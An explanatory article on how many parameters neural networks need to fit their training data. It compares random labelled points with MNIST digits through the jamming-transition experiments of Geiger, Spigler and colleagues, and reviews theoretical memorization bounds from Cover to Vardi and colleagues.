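# How many parameters a neural network needs to fit its training data: random data compared with real images

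## What it means for a network to be just large enough

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the function gives the right outputs for a set of known examples, such as images paired with the name of what they show. A network with too few parameters cannot get every example right, however long it is trained. The critical size is the number of parameters at which it just becomes able to. That size depends on both the number of examples and what they are. *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments from 2018 in which the critical size grew in proportion to the number of examples when these were random points with random labels. For images of handwritten digits, it was smaller and grew more slowly.

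Statisticians have long compared the number of parameters with the number of examples, and many networks in practical use look oversized by that measure. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) lists well-known image classifiers that all had more parameters than the 1.2 million images in their training set, the largest by a factor of about a thousand. Whether such a network has more parameters than it needs depends on the critical size, which for neural networks can't be determined from these counts alone.

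### The network and its parameters

The experiments on random points and digits used fully connected networks, the simplest kind. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds up the products and a bias b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, so it computes σ(w·x + b). The usual choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. In these experiments, the last layer is a single neuron without a ReLU. Its output f(x) is one number, whose sign gives the predicted class.

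The parameter count N is the number of all weights and biases together. One of the networks that Geiger and colleagues trained on digits has ten inputs, five hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 30 neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 10 × 30 = 300 | 30 |
| Four steps from one hidden layer to the next | 4 × 30 × 30 = 3,600 | 4 × 30 = 120 |
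| Last hidden layer to output | 30 | 1 |
| Total | 3,930 | 151 |

That makes 4,081 parameters. Geiger and colleagues give N = 3900 for this network, mostly because they count parameters differently. The network computes the same function if all the weights and the bias feeding into a ReLU neuron are doubled and the weights leading out of it are halved, so one parameter per hidden neuron is redundant. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues explain in a companion paper, *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (2019), that they subtract these redundant parameters. Subtracting 150, a correction of under 4 per cent, leaves 3,931, or roughly 3,900.

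Most of the parameters are between hidden layers, so N grows roughly as the depth times the square of the width, as Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020) note in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*. Doubling the width of the example network to 60 neurons raises the count from 4,081 to 15,361. The experimenters usually varied N by changing the width and keeping the number of layers fixed. N therefore changes in steps, and going from 30 to 31 neurons per layer adds 260 parameters.

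Training starts from random values for all the parameters. Gradient descent then lowers the loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the labels, averaged over the training samples. Each step moves the parameters a small distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, replacing W with W − η∇L(W), where W stands for all the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent does the same using only a changing subset of the samples at each step. Neither method is generally guaranteed to find the lowest possible loss, because the loss of a network can have valleys that are not the deepest one.

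### When a network counts as fitting its data

Let P be the number of training samples, each with an input x and a label y of +1 or −1. A network fits the data if it gives every sample its assigned label. The choice of loss determines how clearly we can tell whether it has done so.

For most of their measurements Geiger and colleagues used the quadratic hinge loss. It compares y·f(x), which is positive when the output has the right sign, with a fixed margin ε:

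Δ = ε − y·f(x), loss = ½ · max(0, Δ)²

With ε = ½ and a sample labeled +1, an output of 0.8 clears the margin and has zero loss. An output of 0.2 has the right sign but falls 0.3 short of the margin, which gives a loss of 0.045. An output of −0.4 has the wrong sign and gives a loss of 0.405. Once every sample clears the margin, the total loss is zero and training stops. The width of the margin matters little for whether a fit exists, because if a network classifies every training sample correctly, scaling up its last layer enough will make it meet the margin of ½ or the margin of 1 that Spigler and colleagues use.

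The more common cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), is never zero for any finite output. It is about 0.37 when y·f(x) is 0.8, about 0.007 at 5 and about 0.00005 at 10. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering it indefinitely by making the weights larger. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear classifiers, on data that a flat boundary can separate. In that setting, the weights keep changing long after every sample is on the correct side, and their direction converges very slowly to that of the boundary with the widest margin. An experimenter who uses cross-entropy has to choose when to stop the run and check whether every output has the right sign, so the answer depends partly on that choice.

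The hinge loss also works well in practice. Geiger and colleagues used it to train a strong image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and got test errors between 3.61 and 3.82 per cent in three runs, against 3.72 per cent with cross-entropy.

### The critical size

A network trained on P samples reaches zero loss if it is wide but not if it is very narrow. The critical size N*(P) is the smallest number of parameters with which a given training procedure fits all P samples.

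Each training run can be plotted as a point on a chart with N on the horizontal axis and P on the vertical axis. Runs towards the lower right, with many parameters and few samples, end at zero loss and form the over-parametrized region. Runs towards the upper left end at some positive loss and form the under-parametrized region. The line between the two regions is N*(P), and the ratio P/N* is the number of samples the network fits per parameter when it is just large enough. Geiger and colleagues call the crossing between the regions a jamming transition, after the way loose grains lock into a solid when packed too densely to avoid touching. In the analogy, the parameters provide room to move, and each sample constrains that movement.

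An experimenter can find the point where a network is just large enough by keeping the number of samples P fixed and narrowing the network until it fails, or by keeping the number of parameters N fixed and adding samples. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) use the second method in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* They train a network on a few samples, and if it gets all of them right, they start again from fresh random weights with a larger set. They repeat this until the network cannot fit a set even after three more attempts. The largest number of samples it fit is its effective model complexity, or EMC.

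The critical size N* depends on the training procedure as well as on the network and the data. It changes slightly with the optimizer, the batch size and the schedule of step sizes. It also varies a little from one random start to the next, although Spigler and colleagues expect this variation in P/N* to vanish when P and N* are large. Some data have no critical size, because no network can fit the same input with two opposite labels.

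### Linear regression as the reference case

In linear regression, a model is generally just large enough to fit its data when it has as many adjustable weights as there are data points. The model is a weighted sum of N fixed functions, f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Nφ_N(x), so requiring it to pass through P points gives P linear equations in the N unknown weights. If N is smaller than P, there is in general no solution. If N is at least P, a solution exists for every possible choice of labels, provided the P × N table of values φᵢ(xⱼ) has full rank, meaning no row is a linear combination of the others. Petersen and Zech illustrate this with 18 points on a smooth curve. With 15 functions, the model approximates the curve well but misses some of the points. With 18, exactly one choice of weights fits every point, and with 40, infinitely many do.

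The boundary is in general N = P, and the labels hardly matter. Fitting eighteen coin flips takes as many parameters as fitting eighteen points on that smooth curve. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues point out an exception. If the labels are a linear function of the inputs, the model can fit any number of samples. For example, the two parameters of a straight line are enough to fit a million points that lie on it. Random labels almost never follow such a function.

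Neural networks differ from this reference case in two ways. First, their output is not linear in the parameters, so comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns is not enough to prove whether a network can fit the data. Second, a classifier has to satisfy inequalities, y·f(x) ≥ ε, whereas regression has to satisfy equations. Any weights that output the exact label, +1 or −1, for every sample also satisfy these inequalities with ε set to ½ or 1. Fitting the classes therefore never takes more parameters in principle than fitting the same labels as exact values, and it may take fewer. Spigler and colleagues stress that N* is not equal to P, although some earlier studies had assumed it was.

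### Random points and handwritten digits

The random data consist of P points drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, so a typical coordinate is about 1 in size. Each point gets its label from a coin flip, so neither its position nor its neighbours' labels help predict its label.

The group used MNIST as its structured data, meaning data whose inputs cluster or vary along few directions and whose labels follow a rule. MNIST is a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. The group labelled the digits as even or odd to get two classes, as in the random case.

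Geiger and colleagues also compressed the images, because with all 784 pixels as inputs, the first layer of the example network would have 23,520 weights, about 86 per cent of its parameters, and N would mostly reflect the resolution of the images. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, and described each image by its position along the top ten. This kept most of the information needed to classify the digits, since with 10,000 samples or more, networks at the critical size still classified over 90 per cent of new digits correctly.

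In this comparison, P cannot exceed 70,000, the number of images in MNIST. The digits also differ from the random points in both their inputs and their labels, so we can't tell from a gap between the two curves alone which difference is responsible.

### Three meanings of "can fit"

Saying that a network can fit P samples has at least three meanings, and each requires different evidence. The first is that the network can represent any labelling. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) defines this to mean that for every set of P inputs and every assignment of values to them, some setting of the weights produces those values. The largest P for which this holds is the network's memorization capacity, though some definitions put a condition on the points. Showing that a network can represent any labelling requires a mathematical proof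 and does not involve training.

"Just large enough" may also mean only that some setting of the weights fits one particular dataset with its actual labels. This can be much easier to satisfy. A line fits a million points with two parameters if the points all lie on it, but two parameters are not enough to fit three points with arbitrary values.

"Just large enough" may also mean that training finds parameter values that fit the data, which is the sense N*(P) records. Training can fail even when such values exist. For example, if the biases in one layer start out too negative, every ReLU in that layer outputs zero, the network gives the same answer to every input, and training can halt at a positive loss however many parameters there are. A run that ends at zero loss has found values that fit, so N*(P) cannot be below the smallest size at which the dataset has a fit. It can be below the size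 needed for arbitrary labels if the actual labels are easy, or above that size if training is inefficient.

A training run can fail because no solution exists or because training does not find one. According to Huang and Deng's (2026) review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, no setting of the parameters reaches zero training error below the threshold, a thin set of solutions appears at the threshold, and above it the solutions typically spread into a large connected region. The claim about existence is exactly right for linear regression with generic labels, but Huang and Deng call the theory for deep nonlinear networks incomplete. Geiger and colleagues allow for both explanations but lean towards the second, that a network just below N* is caught in a local minimum, because the transition moves when the training procedure changes, and the existence of a solution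 does not depend on that procedure. If the second explanation is right, a measured N*(P) is an upper bound on the size that the dataset requires.

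## Random data: the critical size grows in proportion to the sample count

Random points with random labels carry no information about one another, so each additional sample should require about the same number of additional parameters. In the 2018 experiments, small fully connected networks needed about 0.35 parameters per sample, compared with one in linear regression.

### Narrowing a network until training fails

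Geiger et al. and Spigler et al. used the same procedure in their companion papers. For a given P, they started with a network wide enough to fit all the samples, then reduced its width, keeping the number of layers fixed, until it could no longer fit the data within a set number of training steps. They repeated this for other values of P to trace the curve N*(P).

They did this once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the quadratic hinge loss, and the two sets of runs differed in much else:

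| | Cross-entropy runs | Hinge-loss runs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | ADAM, which adapts the step size for each parameter |
| Samples per step | P/2, but at most 1,024 | All P |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2 million |
| Step size (learning rate) | 0.01 for the first half, then 0.001 | 0.0001 at first, ten times smaller after every 250,000 steps |
| Batch normalization (rescaling of each neuron's values over the current batch) | Yes | No |
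| Input dimension d | Independent of the width | Equal to the width |
| Sign of failure | Some samples still misclassified | More than 0.1N samples short of the margin |

The last two rows help interpret the hinge-loss results. In those runs, the input dimension equals the width, so narrowing the network also lowers the dimension of the random points. This would distort the curve if N* depended strongly on dimension, but dimension had little effect in the cross-entropy runs, where the group varied it separately.

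The failure criterion also lets a network with 8,000 parameters pass with 800 samples short of the margin. This tolerance makes little difference in practice, because very few runs end with failures close to the limit.

### Proportional growth, given enough training

The relation between N* and P depends on how long the network is trained. Geiger and colleagues tested this with the cross-entropy loss on networks with five hidden layers and 25 inputs. In short runs, N* rose faster than P, and beyond some number of samples they found no width at which the network classified every sample correctly. With longer training, the curve came down towards a line on which doubling P doubles N*, and it had essentially converged by a million steps. An experimenter who stopped too early could conclude that large sets of random labels are impossible to fit.

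Training also slows near the transition, so any run of finite length gives a slightly high estimate of N*. In their 2020 review, Geiger and colleagues show the same effect in networks with two hidden layers trained on 5,000 images, where the threshold width depended on how much computing time they allowed.

The hinge-loss runs gave very similar results for sample counts P between 500 and 60,000. At 0.35 parameters per sample, 60,000 samples correspond to a network of only about 21,000 parameters, so the direct evidence for proportional growth comes from networks that are tiny by current standards.

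Neither the number of layers nor the input dimension had much effect on N*. Making a network deeper and narrower at the same parameter count did not let it fit more random points. This result is consistent with theorems showing that deep networks can express some functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones, because those theorems are about particular functions and well-chosen weights, not about what training finds on random data.

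Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later found, in contrast, that adding parameters as extra layers let a network fit more additional samples than adding the same number as extra width, even with random labels. They tested vision transformers and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and the inputs were images. Both findings could be right, since Geiger and colleagues had suggested that depth might save parameters only in architectures that exploit structure in the data, such as convolutional networks.

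### The jump between 2.8 and 2.9 samples per parameter

To look at the transition more closely, the group kept the network at about 8,000 parameters and varied the number of samples, P. They used the hinge loss and trained for 10 million steps, five times as long as before. The networks had two hidden layers of 62 neurons, three of 51 or five of 40. Each network had as many inputs as neurons per hidden layer.

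A sample is unsatisfied if it falls short of the margin at the end of training, and N_Δ is the number of such samples. Below 2.8 samples per parameter, training brought N_Δ to zero. Above 2.9, training settled at a positive loss with N_Δ at about 0.75N. Between 2.8 and 2.9, the runs were still changing when they ended. When Geiger and colleagues plotted N_Δ/N against the final loss instead of P/N, almost all the scatter between runs disappeared, and the points for all three depths followed one curve with a jump at zero loss.

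Spigler and colleagues trained the network with three hidden layers 128 times, with P between 21,991 and 25,918. In 37 runs, every sample met the margin. In 74 runs, more than 0.4N samples (over 3,100) did not. Fewer than 20 runs ended in between, and most of these had only one to four unsatisfied samples. The group attributes the runs with one to four unsatisfied samples to limited numerical precision and thinks the other in-between runs stopped too soon.

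At the jump, roughly a quarter of the samples are unsatisfied (0.75 divided by 2.85). Most of these are still classified correctly, because the number of misclassified samples increases only slowly as the loss rises above zero.

A ratio P/N* between 2.8 and 2.9 means 0.345 to 0.357 parameters per sample, so fitting 10,000 random points takes about 3,500 parameters. Fewer than one parameter per sample can be enough because each sample only has to meet the margin.

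Proportional growth has broader support than any particular constant, and the figure of 0.35 does not carry over to all networks. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that the number of randomly labelled samples a network can fit grows roughly linearly with its parameter count, but their networks fitted significantly fewer samples than they had parameters. Their inputs were much larger, and their images came in ten classes rather than two, so each label carried more information. These differences may explain part of the gap.

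### Optimizer, starting weights and activation function

Geiger and colleagues report that P/N* depends slightly on the optimizer, but they do not show the data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later measured how the optimizer affects the number of samples that convolutional networks can fit, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With the true labels, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent fitted more samples than those trained with gradient descent on the full training set, and about as many as those trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that uses estimates of curvature. With random labels, this advantage disappeared. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that the better optimizers fit more samples because they find solutions that generalize better, which is not possible when the labels are random.

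The threshold also depends on the starting weights, at least for images. In the 2020 review, the threshold on digits and photographs changed with the scale of the network's initial output. It tended to be lower at scales where the average of the trained networks made fewer errors on new images. We can't assume the same pattern for random labels, which have no rule to learn.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that networks with ReLU activations fit more samples than those with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function.

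### Why a large enough network does not get stuck

The group also derived an upper limit on N* by arguing that a network can get stuck at a positive loss only if enough unsatisfied samples hold it in place. When the network has many more parameters than samples, there are too few samples to do this.

Suppose training has stopped at a positive loss. Only unsatisfied samples contribute to the loss, so

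L = (1/P) Σ ½Δ_μ²,

where the sum runs over the N_Δ unsatisfied samples and Δ_μ is the amount by which sample μ falls short. If the stopping point is a minimum, the loss must not curve downwards in any direction. The Hessian, the N × N matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature.

With a single parameter, the second derivative of ½Δ² is (Δ′)² + Δ·Δ″. The first term is a square and cannot be negative. The second can be, because Δ is positive for an unsatisfied sample but Δ″ can have either sign. With N parameters, the Hessian splits in the same way into two matrices, H = H₀ + H_p:

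H₀ = (1/P) Σ ∇Δ_μ ∇Δ_μᵀ and H_p = (1/P) Σ Δ_μ ∇²Δ_μ

Here ∇Δ_μ lists the first derivatives of Δ_μ with respect to the parameters, and ∇²Δ_μ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The limit follows in five steps:

1. Each unsatisfied sample adds upward curvature to H₀ along a single direction, ∇Δ_μ. Together the N_Δ samples cover at most N_Δ independent directions, so H₀ is flat in at least N − N_Δ others.
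2. H_p curves downwards in some number of independent directions. Call this number N₋. It equals the number of negative eigenvalues of H_p.
3. If N₋ is larger than N_Δ, some direction is both flat for H₀ and downward for H_p. For example, with N = 100, N_Δ = 40 and N₋ = 50, H₀ is flat in at least 60 dimensions. A space of 100 dimensions cannot hold 60 flat and 50 downward dimensions without an overlap of at least 10. Along a shared direction the loss curves downwards, so the network is not at a minimum.
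4. A minimum with positive loss therefore requires N_Δ ≥ N₋. Since N_Δ cannot exceed the total number of samples, it also requires P ≥ N₋.
5. Write C₀ for the fraction N₋/N. The condition becomes P ≥ C₀N. A network with more than P/C₀ parameters has no minimum with positive loss in which to get stuck, so N* ≤ P/C₀.

Packed grains illustrate what C₀ means. The overlap between two grains corresponds to Δ, and their positions correspond to the parameters. If two overlapping spheres slide sideways past each other, their centres move apart and the overlap shrinks. For spheres, H_p is therefore negative in every direction and C₀ is 1, so a jammed packing needs as many contacts as it has ways to move. Ellipses can also rotate, which can increase the overlap. H_p is then negative in only some directions, and ellipses can jam with fewer contacts. Networks resemble ellipses in that they get stuck with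 about 0.75 unsatisfied samples per parameter.

The ratio N_Δ/N is also at most 1 at the transition. The loss approaches zero at that point, so Δ_μ is close to zero for each unsatisfied sample. Requiring Δ_μ to be zero for all of these samples gives N_Δ equations in N unknowns, which generally have a solution only if N_Δ is at most N.

### The value of C₀ and the correction for kinks

For ReLU networks and random data, Geiger and colleagues argue that C₀ is one half. Reversing the signs of the last layer's weights reverses the output and, in effect, the sign of its curvature. When labels are assigned by coin flip, both versions are equally likely, so upward and downward curvature should be equally common. The argument also assumes that how far a sample falls short is independent of how the output curves there, and Spigler and colleagues call it non-rigorous. Still, about half the measured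 eigenvalues of H_p were negative, both at the start and at the end of training. For tanh networks, the measured C₀ was about 0.43, which gives N* ≤ 2.3P.

For ReLU networks, C₀ = ½ would give N* ≤ 2P, but the derivation assumed that the loss is smooth. A ReLU neuron has a kink where its input is zero, and these kinks create creases in the loss. Training can settle at the bottom of a crease, where the loss rises on both sides, even if both slopes curve downwards. The second derivative does not exist there, so the Hessian does not capture this source of stability.

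The group therefore counted how often a neuron's input was exactly zero for a training sample. Near the transition, this number N_c was 0.21N with five hidden layers and 0.25N with two. For new random points the inputs showed no such pile-up at zero, so it comes from training on those particular samples. If each kink can stabilize one downward direction, the unsatisfied samples only have to stabilize the rest:

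P ≥ N_Δ ≥ N₋ − N_c ≈ ½N − ¼N = ¼N

This gives N* ≤ 4P.

The curvature at the end of training supports the correction. In ReLU networks, about 10 per cent of the Hessian's eigenvalues were still negative, as expected if kinks stop the parameters from moving in those directions, although some of these runs may not have finished. A tanh network, which has no kinks, ended training very close to an ordinary minimum. With 2,232 parameters and 11,000 random samples, it had only 11 negative eigenvalues after 10 million steps and 6 after 100 million.

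### What the limit leaves open

The measured critical size is about 0.35P, less than a tenth of the 4P limit. Two factors of similar size explain the gap. First, the derivation allows for a network held in place by as few as 0.25N unsatisfied samples, but at the jump there are about 0.75N, three times as many. Second, it allows for every sample being unsatisfied, but at the jump only about one in 3.8 is. Multiplying 3 by 3.8 gives 11.4, the ratio of 4 to 0.35.

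The limit is loose because stability is only a necessary condition for getting stuck. Between 0.35P and 4P parameters, the argument does not exclude bad minima. Training still succeeded in that range, either because there are none or because gradient descent from ordinary starting weights does not reach them.

For the same reason, the argument gives no lower limit on N*. A network with few parameters may have stable minima at positive loss, but the derivation does not show that it has them or that training ends in one. The upper bound N_Δ ≤ N does not give a lower limit on N* either, because N_Δ can be a small fraction of P. The argument shows that N* grows at most in proportion to P, and the evidence that it grows that fast for random points comes from the experiments. The same upper limit holds for the handwritten digits, where N* grew more slowly.

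Several steps rest on measurement or assumption, most importantly the value of C₀. Spigler and colleagues conjecture that C₀ stays above zero as networks grow, for typical architectures and datasets. If it shrank towards zero, the limit P/C₀ would grow faster than P. Geiger and colleagues say in the 2020 review that C₀ depends on the architecture, the data and the training, and that nobody can yet control it in advance. It is also hard to measure. The argument needs its value at the bad minima of large networks, but large networks reach zero loss, where H_p vanishes. The values near the end of training therefore come from networks just too small to fit their data.

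The derivation also assumes that H_p has no large share of zero eigenvalues. This assumption fails if the same input appears twice with opposite labels, because the two contributions to H_p can then cancel exactly. The derivation covers where training ends up but includes no estimate of how long training takes.

### When some parameters have no effect

In the derivation, N is the number of parameters that independently affect the output near the training points. This effective number can be smaller than the total number of weights and biases. For example, the weights attached to a neuron that outputs zero for every sample don't count toward N.

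A network with a linear activation function loses far more effective parameters. However many layers it has, its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With ten inputs, it has only 11 effective parameters, even if it has a million weights. Widening it would not help it fit a thousand random points, so N* would not exist. The limit of 4P gives no guarantee here, because the effective parameter count never reaches 4P.

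Geiger and colleagues measured the effective number of parameters in their own networks by calculating how the output responds to each parameter and counting the independent patterns of response. They included the training points and small neighbourhoods around them, since P points alone can reveal at most P patterns. In networks with three hidden layers trained on digits, the effective count was lower than the full count by exactly one per hidden neuron, because ReLU neurons can be rescaled without changing the output. Random data gave the same result. Counting parameters was therefore accurate enough for networks with well-chosen starting weights and layers of equal width. Geiger and colleagues say this would be worth testing in a broader range of networks.

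### Thresholds in simpler models

For some simpler models, theorists can calculate the threshold. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, studied a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, and so md first-layer weights. The inputs are random, the labels are random numbers, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

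The simplest version fixes every output weight at γ√m, where γ is a constant, and trains only the first layer. For very large networks and datasets, whether training reaches zero error depends on γ and on P/(md), the number of samples per first-layer weight. For any ratio below 1, training fits the noise if γ is above a sharp threshold and stops at a positive error if γ is below it. At a given γ, twice as many samples therefore require twice as many weights, the same proportional growth as in the experiments. The calculation approximates the network's errors as Gaussian random functions, but simulations of actual two-layer networks agreed well with it.

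The model also helps explain why training time matters. If training also adjusts the output weights and they start small, they have to grow to order √m before the network can fit the noise. This takes time proportional to m, so wider networks need longer. Something similar may have happened in the short runs of Geiger and colleagues, where no width was enough for large P, although their networks had different starting weights and a different loss.

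*Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks* (Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi, 2024) analyses a second model, a single neuron whose weight vector has a fixed length and whose output may be on the wrong side by up to a set amount. This allowance makes the set of solutions non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two solutions can pass through weights that are not solutions. For random inputs and labels, the paper calculates the exact number of samples per weight above which no solution exists, but gradient descent failed at a lower number. In this model at least, the critical size measured by training is larger than the smallest size at which a solution exists.

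## How few parameters could suffice for arbitrary labels

Trained networks needed about 0.35 parameters per random sample. Mathematicians have also studied how small a network could be if someone who knew all the samples set its weights directly instead of training it. A single neuron needs half a parameter per random sample. For deep networks fitting P samples, the best proven figure fell from about P parameters in 1988 to about √P in 2021. With 60,000 samples, √P is about 245, while the trained networks needed about 21,000 parameters. These figures don't conflict, because the smaller networks need weights with hundreds of digits.

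### Linear classifiers: two random samples per weight

The simplest classifier is a single neuron that outputs the sign of w·x. It has one weight for each of its N inputs, and its decision boundary is a flat surface through the origin. A bias counts as one more weight, attached to an input that always equals 1.

There are 2^P ways to sort P points into two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labellings such a neuron can produce, a result he published in a journal the following year. He assumed that the points are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent. The count is then the same wherever the points lie:

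C(P, N) = 2 · [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ]

Here (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each labelling that the neuron can produce on P points allows at least one label for a new point. It allows both labels if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this is possible for C(P, N−1) of the labellings. Therefore C(P+1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N−1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

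For points in a plane, the neuron has three weights, two for the coordinates and one for the bias, and its boundary is a straight line. If no three points lie on one line, the formula gives:

| Points P | Possible labellings | Labellings a line can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 8 | 256 | 58 | 23% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 134 | 3% |

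If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are those that put opposite corners in the same class.

The share is exactly one half when P = 2N, which is six points here. With more weights, the share falls more sharply around P = 2N. A neuron with 1,000 weights can produce about 99 per cent of the labellings of 1,900 points but only about 1.5 per cent of the labellings of 2,100. Cover therefore proposed two random points per weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier, a figure that agreed with earlier experiments by Koford and Brown.

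This capacity applies to a typical labelling. If the neuron must be able to produce every labelling, the limit is P = N, as in linear regression. The theorems on deeper networks mostly concern this stricter requirement.

The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same figure in 1987 and 1988 by calculating the volume of weight settings that fit a random set of patterns. Capacity is the number of patterns at which this volume vanishes. Mézard, in *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989), notes that the set of solutions is convex in this case and that good algorithms can reach the limit of 2N. Cover also notes that the standard training procedure finds a separating boundary in a finite number of steps whenever one exists. Training a linear classifier can therefore succeed at the smallest size for which a solution exists. Neither argument applies to networks with hidden layers.

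### One hidden layer: about one parameter per sample

In 1988, Eric Baum extended the analysis to networks with a hidden layer of threshold units, which output 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise. He proved that P/d of these units, rounded up, can produce any two-class labelling of P points with d coordinates, again in general position.

The network can separate the two classes by enclosing the smaller one, which has at most P/2 points, in thin slabs. A flat surface can pass through any d of these points, and because the samples are in general position, no other sample lies on it. Two neurons with parallel boundaries, one just on each side of the surface, then pick out exactly those d points. About P/(2d) slabs, with two neurons each, cover the whole class. For 10,000 points with 100 coordinates, this takes 100 hidden neurons. Each has 100 input weights, a bias and an output weight,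 so the network has about 10,200 parameters, or roughly one per sample.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* contains a simpler construction for ReLU networks. It works for any distinct points and any real-valued labels, and it uses 2P + d parameters:

1. Choose a direction a so that the projections x = a·z of the samples z are all different, and number the samples from left to right. This takes d weights, which all hidden neurons share.
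2. Give the network P hidden neurons. Place the kink of the first neuron just before the first sample, the kink of the second between the first and second samples, and so on. This takes P biases.
3. Set the P output weights one after another. The second neuron outputs zero for the first sample, so its output weight can correct the second label without disturbing the first. The third neuron can correct the third label without disturbing the first two, and so on.

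Suppose three samples project to 1, 2 and 3, with labels +1, −1 and +1, and the kinks are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first output weight has to be 2, because 2 × 0.5 = 1. At the second sample, the first neuron contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the second weight has to be −8 to bring the total to −1. By the same method, the third weight is 16. Any other labels for these samples could be fitted the same way, with a different set of weights.

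Later theorems reduced the number of neurons but at first left the number of parameters linear in P. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with two or three hidden layers need only about √P neurons, according to *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2024). Two neighbouring layers of √P neurons have √P × √P = P weights between them, so the parameter count is still about P. Vershynin extended such results to multilayer networks of threshold units in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and Rectified Linear Unit Activations* (2022), settling a question Baum had left open.

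### Packing many labels into one weight

In a 2020 preprint, Park, Lee and colleagues reduced the requirement from linear in P to about P^(2/3) parameters, using a deep network. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) lowered this to about √P, up to logarithmic factors. Its network is 12 neurons wide, and its number of layers also grows roughly as √P.

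Both results require the points to keep a minimum distance δ from each other and the labels to come from a finite set of classes. The network of Vardi and colleagues works like a lookup table whose entries are digits of its own weights:

1. The first layers project every sample onto a line and stretch the line until neighbouring samples are at least 2 apart. The whole-number part of a sample's position is then a unique address.
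2. The samples are in order along the line, and the construction splits them into about √P groups of about √P neighbours. For each group it writes all the addresses one after another as the binary digits of one large number u, and all the labels as the digits of another number w. These numbers are stored in the weights. A sample's position determines its group, and the next layers output the u and w of that group.
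3. The remaining layers read u one address at a time and compare each address with the sample's own. When they match, the network outputs the label at the same place in w.

A group of four samples might have addresses 3, 6, 9 and 12 and labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. Writing each address in four binary digits gives u = 0011 0110 1001 1100, and the labels give w = 1011. For a sample at position 9.4, the network reads 0011 and 0110 without a match, then matches 1001 and outputs the third digit of w, which is 1.

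ReLU neurons can read binary digits by repeated doubling. For example, the binary fraction 0.1011 equals 0.6875. Doubling it gives 1.375, which is at least 1, so the first digit is 1, and subtracting that digit leaves 0.375. Doubling again gives 0.75, so the second digit is 0. The next doubling gives 1.5, so the third digit is 1, and subtracting it leaves 0.5. Doubling that gives 1, so the last digit is also 1. A ReLU network can't exactly reproduce the jump from 0 to 1 in the "at least 1" test, but two ReLU neurons can form a steep ramp just below 1 instead. This is enough because, for a number with finitely many digits, the ramp can be made so narrow that no doubled value falls inside it.

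Grouping saves parameters because all groups share the layers that read the digits. The number of parameters needed to select the right group is proportional to the number of groups, and the number needed to read the digits is proportional to the group size. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 samples need 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 parameters when split into 10 groups of 1,000, but only 100 + 100 = 200 when split into 100 groups of 100. For P samples, the sum is smallest when both terms equal √P.

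The constant factors are large, however. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) gives exact formulas for the width and depth of a similar network. For 60,000 points in the ten-dimensional unit ball, at least 0.1 apart and in two classes, a good choice of settings in these formulas gives a network 29 neurons wide and about 2,500 layers deep. It has about 2.2 million parameters, counting every possible weight between its layers, while the 2P + d construction needs only 120,010. Packing in this form uses fewer parameters than that construction only once there are tens of millions of samples.

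### Lower bounds and the spacing between points

Packing cannot do better than the square root. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a network is the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, for at least one arrangement of the points. Goldberg and Jerrum showed in 1995 that a ReLU network with N parameters has a VC dimension of at most order N². A network that can fit every labelling of P points therefore needs at least order √P parameters. Vardi and colleagues note that their construction nearly matches this bound, provided that the number of classes, the size of the region containing the points and 1/δ all grow no faster than some power of P.

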